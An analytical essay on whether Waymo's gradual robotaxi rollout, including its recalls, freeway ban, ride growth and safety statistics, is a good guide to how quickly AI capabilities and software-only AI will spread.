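# Waymo's slow rollout as evidence that advanced AI will spread gradually

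## What does Timothy B. Lee argue from Waymo's history?

On May 31, 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans for its driverless fleet. Waymo runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that passengers hail with an app. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but the company reached that scale later than its own people expected when they ordered the minivans.

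The journalist Timothy B. Lee opens his January 2025 post *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* by recalling his excitement at that order (Lee, 2025). He had started covering self-driving cars more thoroughly a year earlier because he believed the technology was close to large-scale commercial use. The post's subtitle likens the mood of the AI industry in 2025 to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has followed self-driving since 2016. *About Timothy B. Lee* also lists a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and earlier jobs at the Washington Post, Vox.com and Ars Technica. His warning is more interesting because he misjudged 2018 himself, though he may also give that mistake too much weight.

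Forecasters would call this reference-class forecasting. They choose a set of past cases that seem to resemble the new one, called the reference class, and base their starting estimate on how those cases turned out. For example, an engineer estimating how long a tunnel will take to build would first check how long earlier tunnels took, then study the plans for the new one. The method is a useful check on the optimism of people close to a project. But its reliability depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one, and Lee's reference class contains only one industry.

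It also matters whether Lee expects capability or diffusion to be slow. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through firms, institutions and households. The gap between the two is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they expect its effects to arrive gradually, over decades according to the summary in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes finer distinctions in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He complains that people jump between the separate time scales on which technologies develop and reach users, and so make "outrageously wrong" predictions. AI could become capable slowly and then spread fast, or the reverse, and Waymo's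 history offers some evidence about the speed of both capability and diffusion.

### The five premises

Lee had already drawn the comparison in August 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Self-Driving Cars*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. Pulled together from nearly two hours of talk, the argument has five premises:

1. Impressive demonstrations come early.
2. The last few per cent of cases are the hardest.
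3. People cannot use the system unsupervised until it handles those cases reliably.
4. After that, expansion proceeds place by place.
5. Other valuable uses of AI resemble driving in these respects.

If all five hold, anyone who extrapolates from a good demonstration will expect economic change too soon.

Lee's evidence for early demonstrations comes from Waymo's own report to California regulators. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the company reported in February 2017 that its safety drivers (the employees who sit at the wheel ready to take over) had needed to do so about once every 5,000 miles during 2016. Lee suspects some cherry-picking in that count, but he thinks Waymo sincerely believed that a national taxi service was near. Passengers could easily have believed it too. Lee points out that you can't learn from a faultless 20-mile test drive whether a car drives as well as a person.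 One such ride wouldn't even let a passenger distinguish a car that errs every 5,000 miles from one that errs every 300, roughly the crowdsourced figure in 2024 for Tesla's driver-assistance software. If mistakes fall at random, the first car will finish 99.6 per cent of 20-mile drives without a mistake, and the second about 94 per cent.

The service that Waymo launched in 2018 kept its safety drivers for about two years and stayed very small through 2021. Lee admits that he does not fully know why. His best guess is the long tail of edge cases, the many rare situations that together cause most of a system's remaining failures. His main example is the emergency scene. On an ordinary street, a car can follow the lanes, signs and lights. At a crash, a police officer waves traffic across those lanes, every driver improvises, and the car has to work out what each of them will do next. Lee estimates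 that such scenes occur perhaps once every 10,000 or 100,000 miles, so the software has few training examples, and staging a realistic crash with dozens of cars is expensive. A fleet still encounters these scenes routinely, since Waymo had driven about 20 million driverless miles when Lee spoke and his rates imply between 200 and 2,000 of them over that distance.

When a safety driver is on board, the car's rare failures hardly matter because the human takes over. Without one, Lee says, a car that copes 99.9 per cent of the time is "still getting stuck all the time" and may sometimes drive at people. He says Waymo spent the previous five years getting from 99.9 per cent to something like a viable service. Most of a driverless car's commercial value therefore comes late in its development, once it is good enough for the company to remove the safety driver.

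Freeways held Waymo back for a related reason. On a city street, a car that can't handle a situation can simply stop. At 70 miles an hour, it first has to reach a shoulder or an exit, perhaps half a mile away, because stopping abruptly risks a collision from behind. Freeway driving therefore came late for driverless cars, even though it looks easy to anyone who has used driver assistance. In *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, published in November 2025, Lee (2025) recalls a race between a Tesla and a Waymo that a YouTuber staged across Phoenix in 2023, more than two years earlier. The Tesla took the interstate and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo kept to surface streets and took nearly 55.

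Lee argues that even a successful driverless car service takes years to expand. He thinks of a driverless car as a service with a coverage area, like a mobile phone network. Waymo owns its cars, so it has to build depots where staff charge, clean and repair them, and it has to send someone out when an empty car gets a flat tyre. By August 2024 it had expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco and was starting on Los Angeles and Austin. Lee thought it might cover the country in five to ten years if its growth held up, and he did not consider this slow. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Uber and Lyft had also taken a few years to go national, and that Waymo was growing about as fast as one would expect of a company that thought it had a successful product.

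### From cars to doctors

Lee's argument then depends on whether other uses of AI resemble driving, and he has less evidence for that. He said the language-model market of 2024 felt "a lot like that early self driving market". He remembered companies that were sixth or seventh best at self-driving and failed, and he expected some second-tier model developers to fail within a year or two. He did not expect as deep a crash, because language models already had paying uses such as customer service. He also saw a similarity in how people underestimate the long tail, when they see a model do 90 per cent of a job and assume the rest will follow soon.

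Lee's main example is a doctor. He thought a language model could probably handle a routine visit, which follows something close to a checklist. But doctors are valuable partly because, in rare cases, they notice that a situation is very strange and that a result from a checkup two years ago is relevant. The models of 2024 seemed to him "pretty bad" at that sort of reasoning. He doubted that scaling up the same design would necessarily fix the problem and guessed that a deeper improvement might take a few years, but he didn't rule out that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, would be capable of it.

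The example shows reasonably well that medicine, like driving, has a long tail of unusual cases. It doesn't show that medical AI would have to expand city by city, because a model that can recognise a strange case in Phoenix can recognise one in Detroit without a new depot. Lee also grants that language models, unlike cars, don't kill anybody, which weakens the premise about reliability for many uses.

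Lee held this view loosely, telling Labenz that he had no "super strong prior" and "a lot of uncertainty". Self-driving had made him distrust confident claims that more scaling will make everything work. Self-driving cars improved very quickly between about 2014 and 2016, but the surprises after that were bad. Lee expects AI to reach a similar period on the far side of an S-curve (progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens out), but he did not claim to know when.

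### Regulation was a minor cause in 2024

Lee thought the technology was the main thing slowing Waymo, followed by the business, and that regulation mattered little. "I really do not think there's much in the way of policy barriers here," he told The Cognitive Revolution. California had approved service all the way down the San Francisco Peninsula several months earlier, but Waymo had not started it. Lee thought this was because the company did not yet trust its cars on freeways. Ten years before, he would have expected regulators to require some kind of approval for the finished technology. Instead, carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Waymo adds sensors and computers to vehicles that are already certified. The states regulate drivers. California is among the strictest but had still issued licences without much trouble, and Texas let almost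 anybody operate. When Labenz asked what a president could do to speed things up, Lee said Washington could override state and local rules, but that these were not "a huge factor".

The argument applies beyond driverless cars because rare and difficult cases turn up in almost any skilled job. If permits had caused the delay instead, Waymo's record would be a guide only to uses of AI that need permits.

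Regulators restrict Waymo more now than they did when Lee discounted their influence. Lee (2025) writes in *Hardware is hard* that in April 2025 he had to walk to the edge of an economy parking lot to hail a Waymo, because the company did not have permission to operate at Los Angeles International Airport. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Waymo off the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway service altogether, according to Binkowski's (2026) gleefully hostile account, *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain*.

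### Slow to work or slow to spread

Until around 2020, when Waymo first removed its safety drivers, the company was limited by what its cars could do. It had ordered vehicles and opened a service, but its cars could not handle the hard cases without a safety driver. Waymo ordered the minivans during this period, so strictly speaking, Lee's comparison with 2018 supports the claim that AI will become capable slowly. The emergency scenes and the doctor support the same claim.

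The years since 2020 are mostly evidence about diffusion, although some capabilities, such as freeway driving, were still missing. Lee's writing on Waymo also shifted toward diffusion. Later in August 2024, Lee (2024), in *Waymo is growing exponentially*, described the company's challenges as "increasingly economics and logistics rather than technology". A year later, after Tesla had opened its own robotaxi service, the subtitle of *Tesla is (still) following in Waymo’s footsteps* (2025) read "Scaling a robotaxi service takes years, not months." Both statements support the claim that capable AI will spread slowly, as does *Hardware is hard*, which sets out to explain why robot services are so slow and expensive to scale up. But all three concern machines that somebody has to buy, park and repair, so they don't directly support a forecast about AI that people use through a browser.

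The distinction matters more now that expectations for AI have risen. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the most dramatic forecasts into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Lee's long tail is a reason to doubt the first two claims, while the depots and city-by-city launches are relevant only to the third.

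### Has Lee changed his mind?

In May 2025, Lee argued firmly that AI capabilities would improve slowly. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) was unconvinced by *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a team of AI researchers and writers predicted that AI would dramatically change the world within three years. He told readers there would be no "fast takeoff" in 2027, meaning no sudden, self-reinforcing jump in what AI can do.

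By February 2026 his objections had become more specific. On AI Summer's *Dean is back!* (2026), an episode of the podcast he hosts with the policy writer Dean Ball, Ball argued that coding agents such as Claude Code had come close to "digital AGI", able to do almost anything a person can do on a computer provided that the user knows what to ask for. Lee was more measured. Users still supplied crucial guidance on how to structure a program, he said, and the models still struggled to plan over long stretches of work. These are claims about capability again, but the bar has moved. In 2024 the missing skill was abstract reasoning over a long record, and eighteen months later it was long-range planning. A critic could fairly call that a retreat. Lee could reply that this is how a long tail looks from inside, with each solved problem exposing a harder one. (The scepticism about an "intelligence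 explosion" in that episode came from Ball.)

The headlines in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, from June to early August 2026 don't suggest that he has changed his mind. In June, Lee wrote of the image understanding of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that "neither one is all that good". In July, the newsletter covered an OpenAI model that decisively beat top human programmers at a world coding competition, with a subtitle saying, in effect, that programmers were not obsolete yet. That combination fits the claim that AI will spread slowly much better than the claim that its capabilities will improve slowly.

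Later evidence counts against the view that AI was progressing at a modest pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with what happened in the eighteen months to October 2026, a period that starts almost exactly when Lee was recommending articles on the modest pace of progress. Nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress.

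It is not yet known whether a fast takeoff will happen, and Lee's prediction still has all of 2027 to run. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) found several other prominent forecasters revising their timelines that month, as well as many sceptics.

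## How fast did Waymo expand, and what held it back?

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, well before deep learning became dominant in the field, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Eleven years later, in October 2020, the company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars did not finish their first million miles without a human driver until early 2023, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over that distance of the kind that drivers report to the police. The total then rose quickly, and Loupia (2026) put it at 271 million miles in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

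Waymo's rides also grew quickly, from about 50,000 a week in 2024 to about 500,000 a week in 2026. A tenfold rise in 24 months means that rides doubled about every seven months.

That average combines fast early growth with slower growth later. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 weekly rides in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that it would likely reach a million by early 2026 if the rate held. Growth slowed instead, and in February 2026 the company was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The newest detailed figures cover only California, where regulators publish ride counts. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year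 earlier.

| Period | Weekly rides | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 10,000 to 250,000 | about 5 months |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | 250,000 to 400,000 | about 15 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California only | up 50% to 357,000 | about 20 months |

The last row probably understates national growth because it leaves out every new city outside California. Waymo also spent part of that summer without freeway rides, and California ridership dipped in July and August. Still, anyone who extends the seven-month doubling into the future assumes that growth will speed up again.

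The difference matters because Waymo is still tiny. Americans make several billion trips of all kinds each week, so Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides are roughly one trip in 10,000. Ten more doublings would bring it to about a tenth of all trips. That would take just under six years at seven months per doubling, and about seventeen years at twenty months. Even at the faster rate, Waymo would have only 0.3 per cent of trips after three years. Most Americans could reasonably say then that robotaxis had made no progress, even though Waymo would have grown 32-fold.

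The number of cities has risen more abruptly. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026. It reached 14 cities in September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it had 15. That is fast for Waymo but short of its plan. In February, the company had said that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo.

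### Where the clock starts

Waymo was serving 14 cities in September 2026, 17 years after Google started the project. That was a little over eight years after the minivan order that excited Lee, just under six years after the service opened to the public in Phoenix, and a little over three years after the point in 2023 when it was giving 10,000 rides a week.

The 17-year figure is the least useful for forecasting AI, because for most of the first decade nobody had a car that could do the job. Eight years is a fair estimate of the wait after a demonstration good enough to persuade informed people. Diffusion alone should be measured from when the product worked, but that date is hard to pin down. The Phoenix service of 2020 worked in its own suburbs, but it couldn't take passengers on freeways, and Waymo still had to show that its cars could manage San Francisco. A defensible range for the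 diffusion lag is therefore three to six years, and Waymo was still a very small business at the end of that period.

Early in 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 per cent, and by 2018 he put it below 50 per cent. In July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted, and he paid up.

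Christiano's account doesn't fit well with the usual story of an industry carried away by its own promises. The people he consulted in 2016 were sceptical, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought his number was crazy. He later decided he should have said 30 to 40 per cent, given what he knew at the time.

Waymo met Christiano's bar about three years late. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and must have served eleven cities by the end of August, just before three more opened in September, so it reached its tenth between February and August. A strict judge might choose a later date, because Waymo admits riders in stages. People in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could not all download the app and hail a car until October 14, according to that day's edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In the month he lost, Christiano made a new forecast, with a median of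 two and a half years for ten of the fifty largest cities. That pointed to the start of 2026 and was less than a year too early. Anyone who had taken the lost bets as proof that robotaxis were decades away would have been much further off.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Rare driving situations still hold Waymo back, most clearly on freeways. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before it offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to a company spokesperson cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Six months later, it had to stop offering them. Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction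 zones*.

After Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July, it had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's freeway ban followed two days later, and Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

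Eleven incidents in forty days is a very low rate. Waymo had earlier reported driving more than four million miles a week, including on city streets, which works out to about one incident every two million miles. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. Waymo's engineers had already tried once to fix the fault. But construction workers stand in closed lanes, so even this rate was enough to get the service suspended.

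On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, over a failure in a situation much like the emergency scenes that Lee described in 2024. A car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo can update its whole fleet quickly once engineers have a remedy, but finding one that works takes longer. Late in 2025, it sent out an update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now studying happened afterward.

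The cars also need frequent help on ordinary days. Hubbard counted 161,824 times that remote staff assisted a car in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Many of these may be trivial questions, and they aren't comparable to a safety driver's emergency takeovers, but they do mean that Waymo's staff costs rise with its mileage.

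Snow's effect on Waymo's expansion is harder to judge, because Waymo has barely driven in snow in public service. The 220 million miles on its safety dashboard to March 2026 come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, with the first three accounting for 90 per cent. The first winter of service in Denver will provide more evidence about snow than all of those miles.

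### New cities, cars and money

Waymo has to prepare for each new city. It relies on high-definition maps, which some rivals consider unnecessary, and it runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads before it admits riders. This preparation surely explains some of the delay before 2025. It explains less now, because Waymo opened eight cities in seven months and must have been preparing many of them at once. In October 2026, Waymo was also adding nearly 250 square miles to five existing service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

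Waymo needs a lot of money for cars and depots, and it has been able to raise it. It took in $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reports that Other Bets, the division of Google's parent Alphabet that contains Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't separate Waymo's share of that loss, so outsiders can only guess how much it costs Waymo to provide a ride.

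A shortage of vehicles doesn't seem to have held Waymo back in California in 2026. It drove 18 per cent more miles there in the third quarter than in the second, but rides fell by 3 per cent. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41 per cent to nearly 48 per cent. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that had outgrown demand, cars preparing new territory and disruption from the freeway pause. If the fleet had outgrown demand, Waymo was limited that summer by a lack of riders rather than by the kind of physical bottleneck Lee emphasises.

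### Permits, recalls and Cruise

Waiting for state permits delayed Waymo in some places, probably including San Diego. In mid-August 2026, California's utilities commission let the company expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo was admitting its first public riders in San Diego by September 2, within three weeks of the approval, so it was presumably ready before the approval came. On the San Francisco Peninsula in 2024, by contrast, Waymo had held a permit for months without using it.

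The freeway ban resulted from problems with Waymo's software. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enough evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The order covered only California, and Waymo voluntarily withdrew from freeways in the other states. Even without the DMV, the cars would still have had trouble recognising closed lanes. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the company's service on surface streets has continued.

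Regulators treated General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, much more harshly after it lost their trust. In October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

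Cruise had been Waymo's closest American rival and was expanding into new cities faster. Its fall gives Waymo a strong reason to be cautious, and this caution probably delays expansion more than the permits do. It is also the hardest cause of delay to measure, because there is no public record when managers postpone a launch out of caution.

### How many miles prove a car safe?

Even with a perfectly safe car, it would take time to show that it was safer than human drivers, because deaths on the road are rare. If a car has fatal crashes at random at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so a company with no fatal crash in n miles can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the company would need about 273 million miles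 without a fatal crash to be 95 per cent confident that its rate is lower than theirs.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation and got 275 million miles. They noted that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo, at four million miles a week, covers it in about 16 months. Running a large commercial service is the only practical way to collect the proof, so a careful company has to expand before it can show statistically that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers.

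Waymo's 271 million miles almost match RAND's threshold, but that threshold assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one fatal crash, the upper bound on the death rate after n miles rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed rises to about 430 million miles, or about nine more months of driving at the same pace. The national rate is an imperfect benchmark anyway, because it includes rural highways, where Waymo doesn't operate.

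Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is already strong. The June edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million miles. The company's dashboard puts this at 47 fewer crashes, which implies that humans would have had about 50 and Waymo had about three. At that human rate, 13 million miles without such a crash would be enough to pass the same statistical test, and Waymo had driven further than that by August 2024.

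These are the company's own comparisons, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Its figures were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. A safety record from one city is therefore a poor guide to the next, which is a good argument for Waymo's practice of testing each city separately.

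### Would better AI have been quicker?

In August 2026 Waymo argued publicly that better AI offers no shortcut to operating safely at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after an error. He also defended the expensive parts of Waymo's approach, lidar, radar and detailed maps, saying that AI can't interpret things it has no way to detect.

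Waymo has an interest in saying that safe driving requires years of testing and hundreds of millions of miles, because if that's true, its rivals are years behind. Its own history is less clear-cut. Over the years it has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and its fastest run of city launches came after that change. Outsiders can't tell how much the better models contributed. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, and how quickly they can expand without safety drivers will be better evidence of how much testing is needed than anything Waymo publishes.

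## Does software-only AI face the same obstacles?

Waymo has to buy cars, build depots and map streets before it can sell rides in a new city, while a developer of language models can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost as soon as it is ready. Many people who expect AI to spread quickly therefore doubt that Waymo is a useful precedent for software-only AI, which works through computers and networks and needs no new machine where it is used.

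Lee conceded part of this in 2024, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that the obvious difference is that language models "don't kill anybody". He said a driverless car has to be nearly perfect before it is a product, whereas a language model can earn money in narrow jobs it already does well or in jobs where a person checks its output. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, added that a business can rearrange its work so the model gets only tasks it can handle. Waymo can't do much of that, and Lee had argued earlier in the interview that rebuilding streets would barely help driverless cars because no road design prevents crashes and other unusual events. But he remained doubtful about "the really big stuff", such as AI doctors, lawyers and programmers.

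The fullest version of the objection is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that cautious institutions matter much less. A hospital may spend months in meetings about buying one prediction tool while its doctors type treatment plans into ChatGPT and ask whether they have missed anything. They can do this because a language model is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. AI companies face even fewer obstacles because they can immediately use their newest models in their own research. In response to the decades that self-driving took, the group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice.

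The group admits that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories. The dispute is about other uses of AI, and it is easier to judge by looking at particular products. The table compares a chatbot, a coding agent (a model that writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps) and an AI doctor that treats patients without a physician approving each decision. Each row covers a deployment friction, meaning something that delays the use of a system that is already capable.

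| Friction | Chatbot | Coding agent | AI doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment at the point of use | None | None | None for advice, but examinations need staff and instruments |
| Geography | Very little | Differences between companies' systems | Differences between hospitals and jurisdictions |
| Permits | Few | Few | Many |
| Cost of error | Usually low | Low for a prototype, high for a bank | High |
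| Chance of human review | High, by the user | High, with automated tests to help | High, but review uses up doctors' time |
| Learning from trial and error | Fast | Fastest where tests exist | Slow |

### Equipment, places and permits

Even people who take the comparison with driving seriously concede that equipment is less of an obstacle for software. Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and says he gets many of his intuitions about AI from it. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, but added that large-scale knowledge work will still take a huge amount of computing. Companies therefore still have to build data centres, but one data centre can serve customers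 in every city.

Location matters for software-only AI too, at least in medicine. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts, according to a passage by Narayanan and Kapoor quoted in Second Thoughts. If medical AI generally behaves like this, someone will have to test it in each hospital, much as Waymo tests its cars in each city.

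The AI Futures Project replies that such tools are simple, outdated statistical predictors from the 2010s that have little in common with language models. Patel made a related argument to Karpathy, that engineers spent much of the self-driving decade on basic perception and common sense. Today's models already have these, he argued, so moving AI into a new line of work should be like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced that the models already provide so much, because they are still fallible and have many gaps. But if Patel is right, Waymo's record is rather encouraging, because the company opened eight cities in seven months once its system worked.

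The three products differ most in how permits constrain them. Nobody can run a driverless taxi without the authorities noticing, but an employee can use a chatbot against company policy, and a patient can ask one for a diagnosis. Sources disagree about how much doctors use chatbots in clinical work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and they note that many other uses are mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes.

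Neither figure shows that doctors are handing their decisions over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage this. Permits therefore barely slow an AI that advises a doctor, but they could delay by years an AI that replaces one. The two have very different economic effects, and a count of doctors who use AI doesn't distinguish between them.

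### What one mistake costs

People evidently forgive chatbots for errors that would put a robotaxi company out of business. Cruise never recovered after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, caused it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post graphic abuse for hours. The company behind Grok took it down only briefly, and the AI Futures Project observes that millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Lee's remark that language models don't kill anybody is harder to defend than it was in 2024, since Narayanan and Kapoor now list "AI psychosis" among the harms of chatbots, but such harms have not kept the public away.

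Errors can do more harm once software acts for its user. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that Asterisk magazine published in April 2025, Narayanan said that the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between agents that work well and agents that don't. He found OpenAI's Deep Research more useful than a shopping agent because it writes a report, which the reader can discard, while a shopping agent spends money.

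Karpathy extended the point to programming. A demonstration may work 90 per cent of the time, which he calls the first nine. Reaching 99 per cent takes a second nine, 99.9 per cent a third, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said his team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in about five years. He thought serious software needed high reliability, as driving does, because one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel noted that human drivers make a mistake about every seven years, and that a coding agent, which writes code constantly, would do the equivalent of seven years' work much sooner.

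Within months, Karpathy had changed his mind about the agents themselves. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His example, as reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard. He described what he wanted in plain English, and the agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems on its own. He said the same work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

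This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI product must spend years getting from an impressive demonstration to everyday use. It is much weaker evidence against Karpathy's claim about nines. A hobby dashboard is a low-stakes example, since its owner loses only an evening if it fails, and Karpathy himself attached "a number of asterisks" to his verdict. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises a later interview as making a similar point, that people still have to check the result and remain responsible for the quality of code they delegate.

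### A hundred steps in a row

Compounding errors help to explain how coding agents could improve so abruptly. If an agent completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, it gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. An improvement that a user might barely notice in any single step can therefore turn an agent that fails at most 100-step tasks into one that completes most of them.

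*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around to calculate how long a task an agent can finish at a given success rate s. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, setting pᴴ = s gives a task length of H = ln s / ln p steps. For even odds of success, H is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so each extra nine makes the feasible task about ten times longer. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes equal work is therefore less discouraging for software than it sounds. A company can sell a coding agent that handles 69-step tasks while still working towards 693-step ones, whereas Waymo could sell almost nothing until it had most of the nines it needed.

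Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could finish 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could finish half the time. Independent errors would make them only about three times shorter, so the models were failing at short tasks more often than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In its alternative account, runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

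The formula also leaves out correction, where software has its biggest advantage over driving. Suppose the 99 per cent agent checks every step, catches nine errors in ten, and retries the step once whenever it catches one. The error rate per step falls from 1 to about 0.11 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. This improvement doesn't require a better model, and the agent repeats only about one step per task on average. It can also repeat the entire task. If a reliable test can tell whether a finished program works, five independent attempts at 37 per cent each give a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

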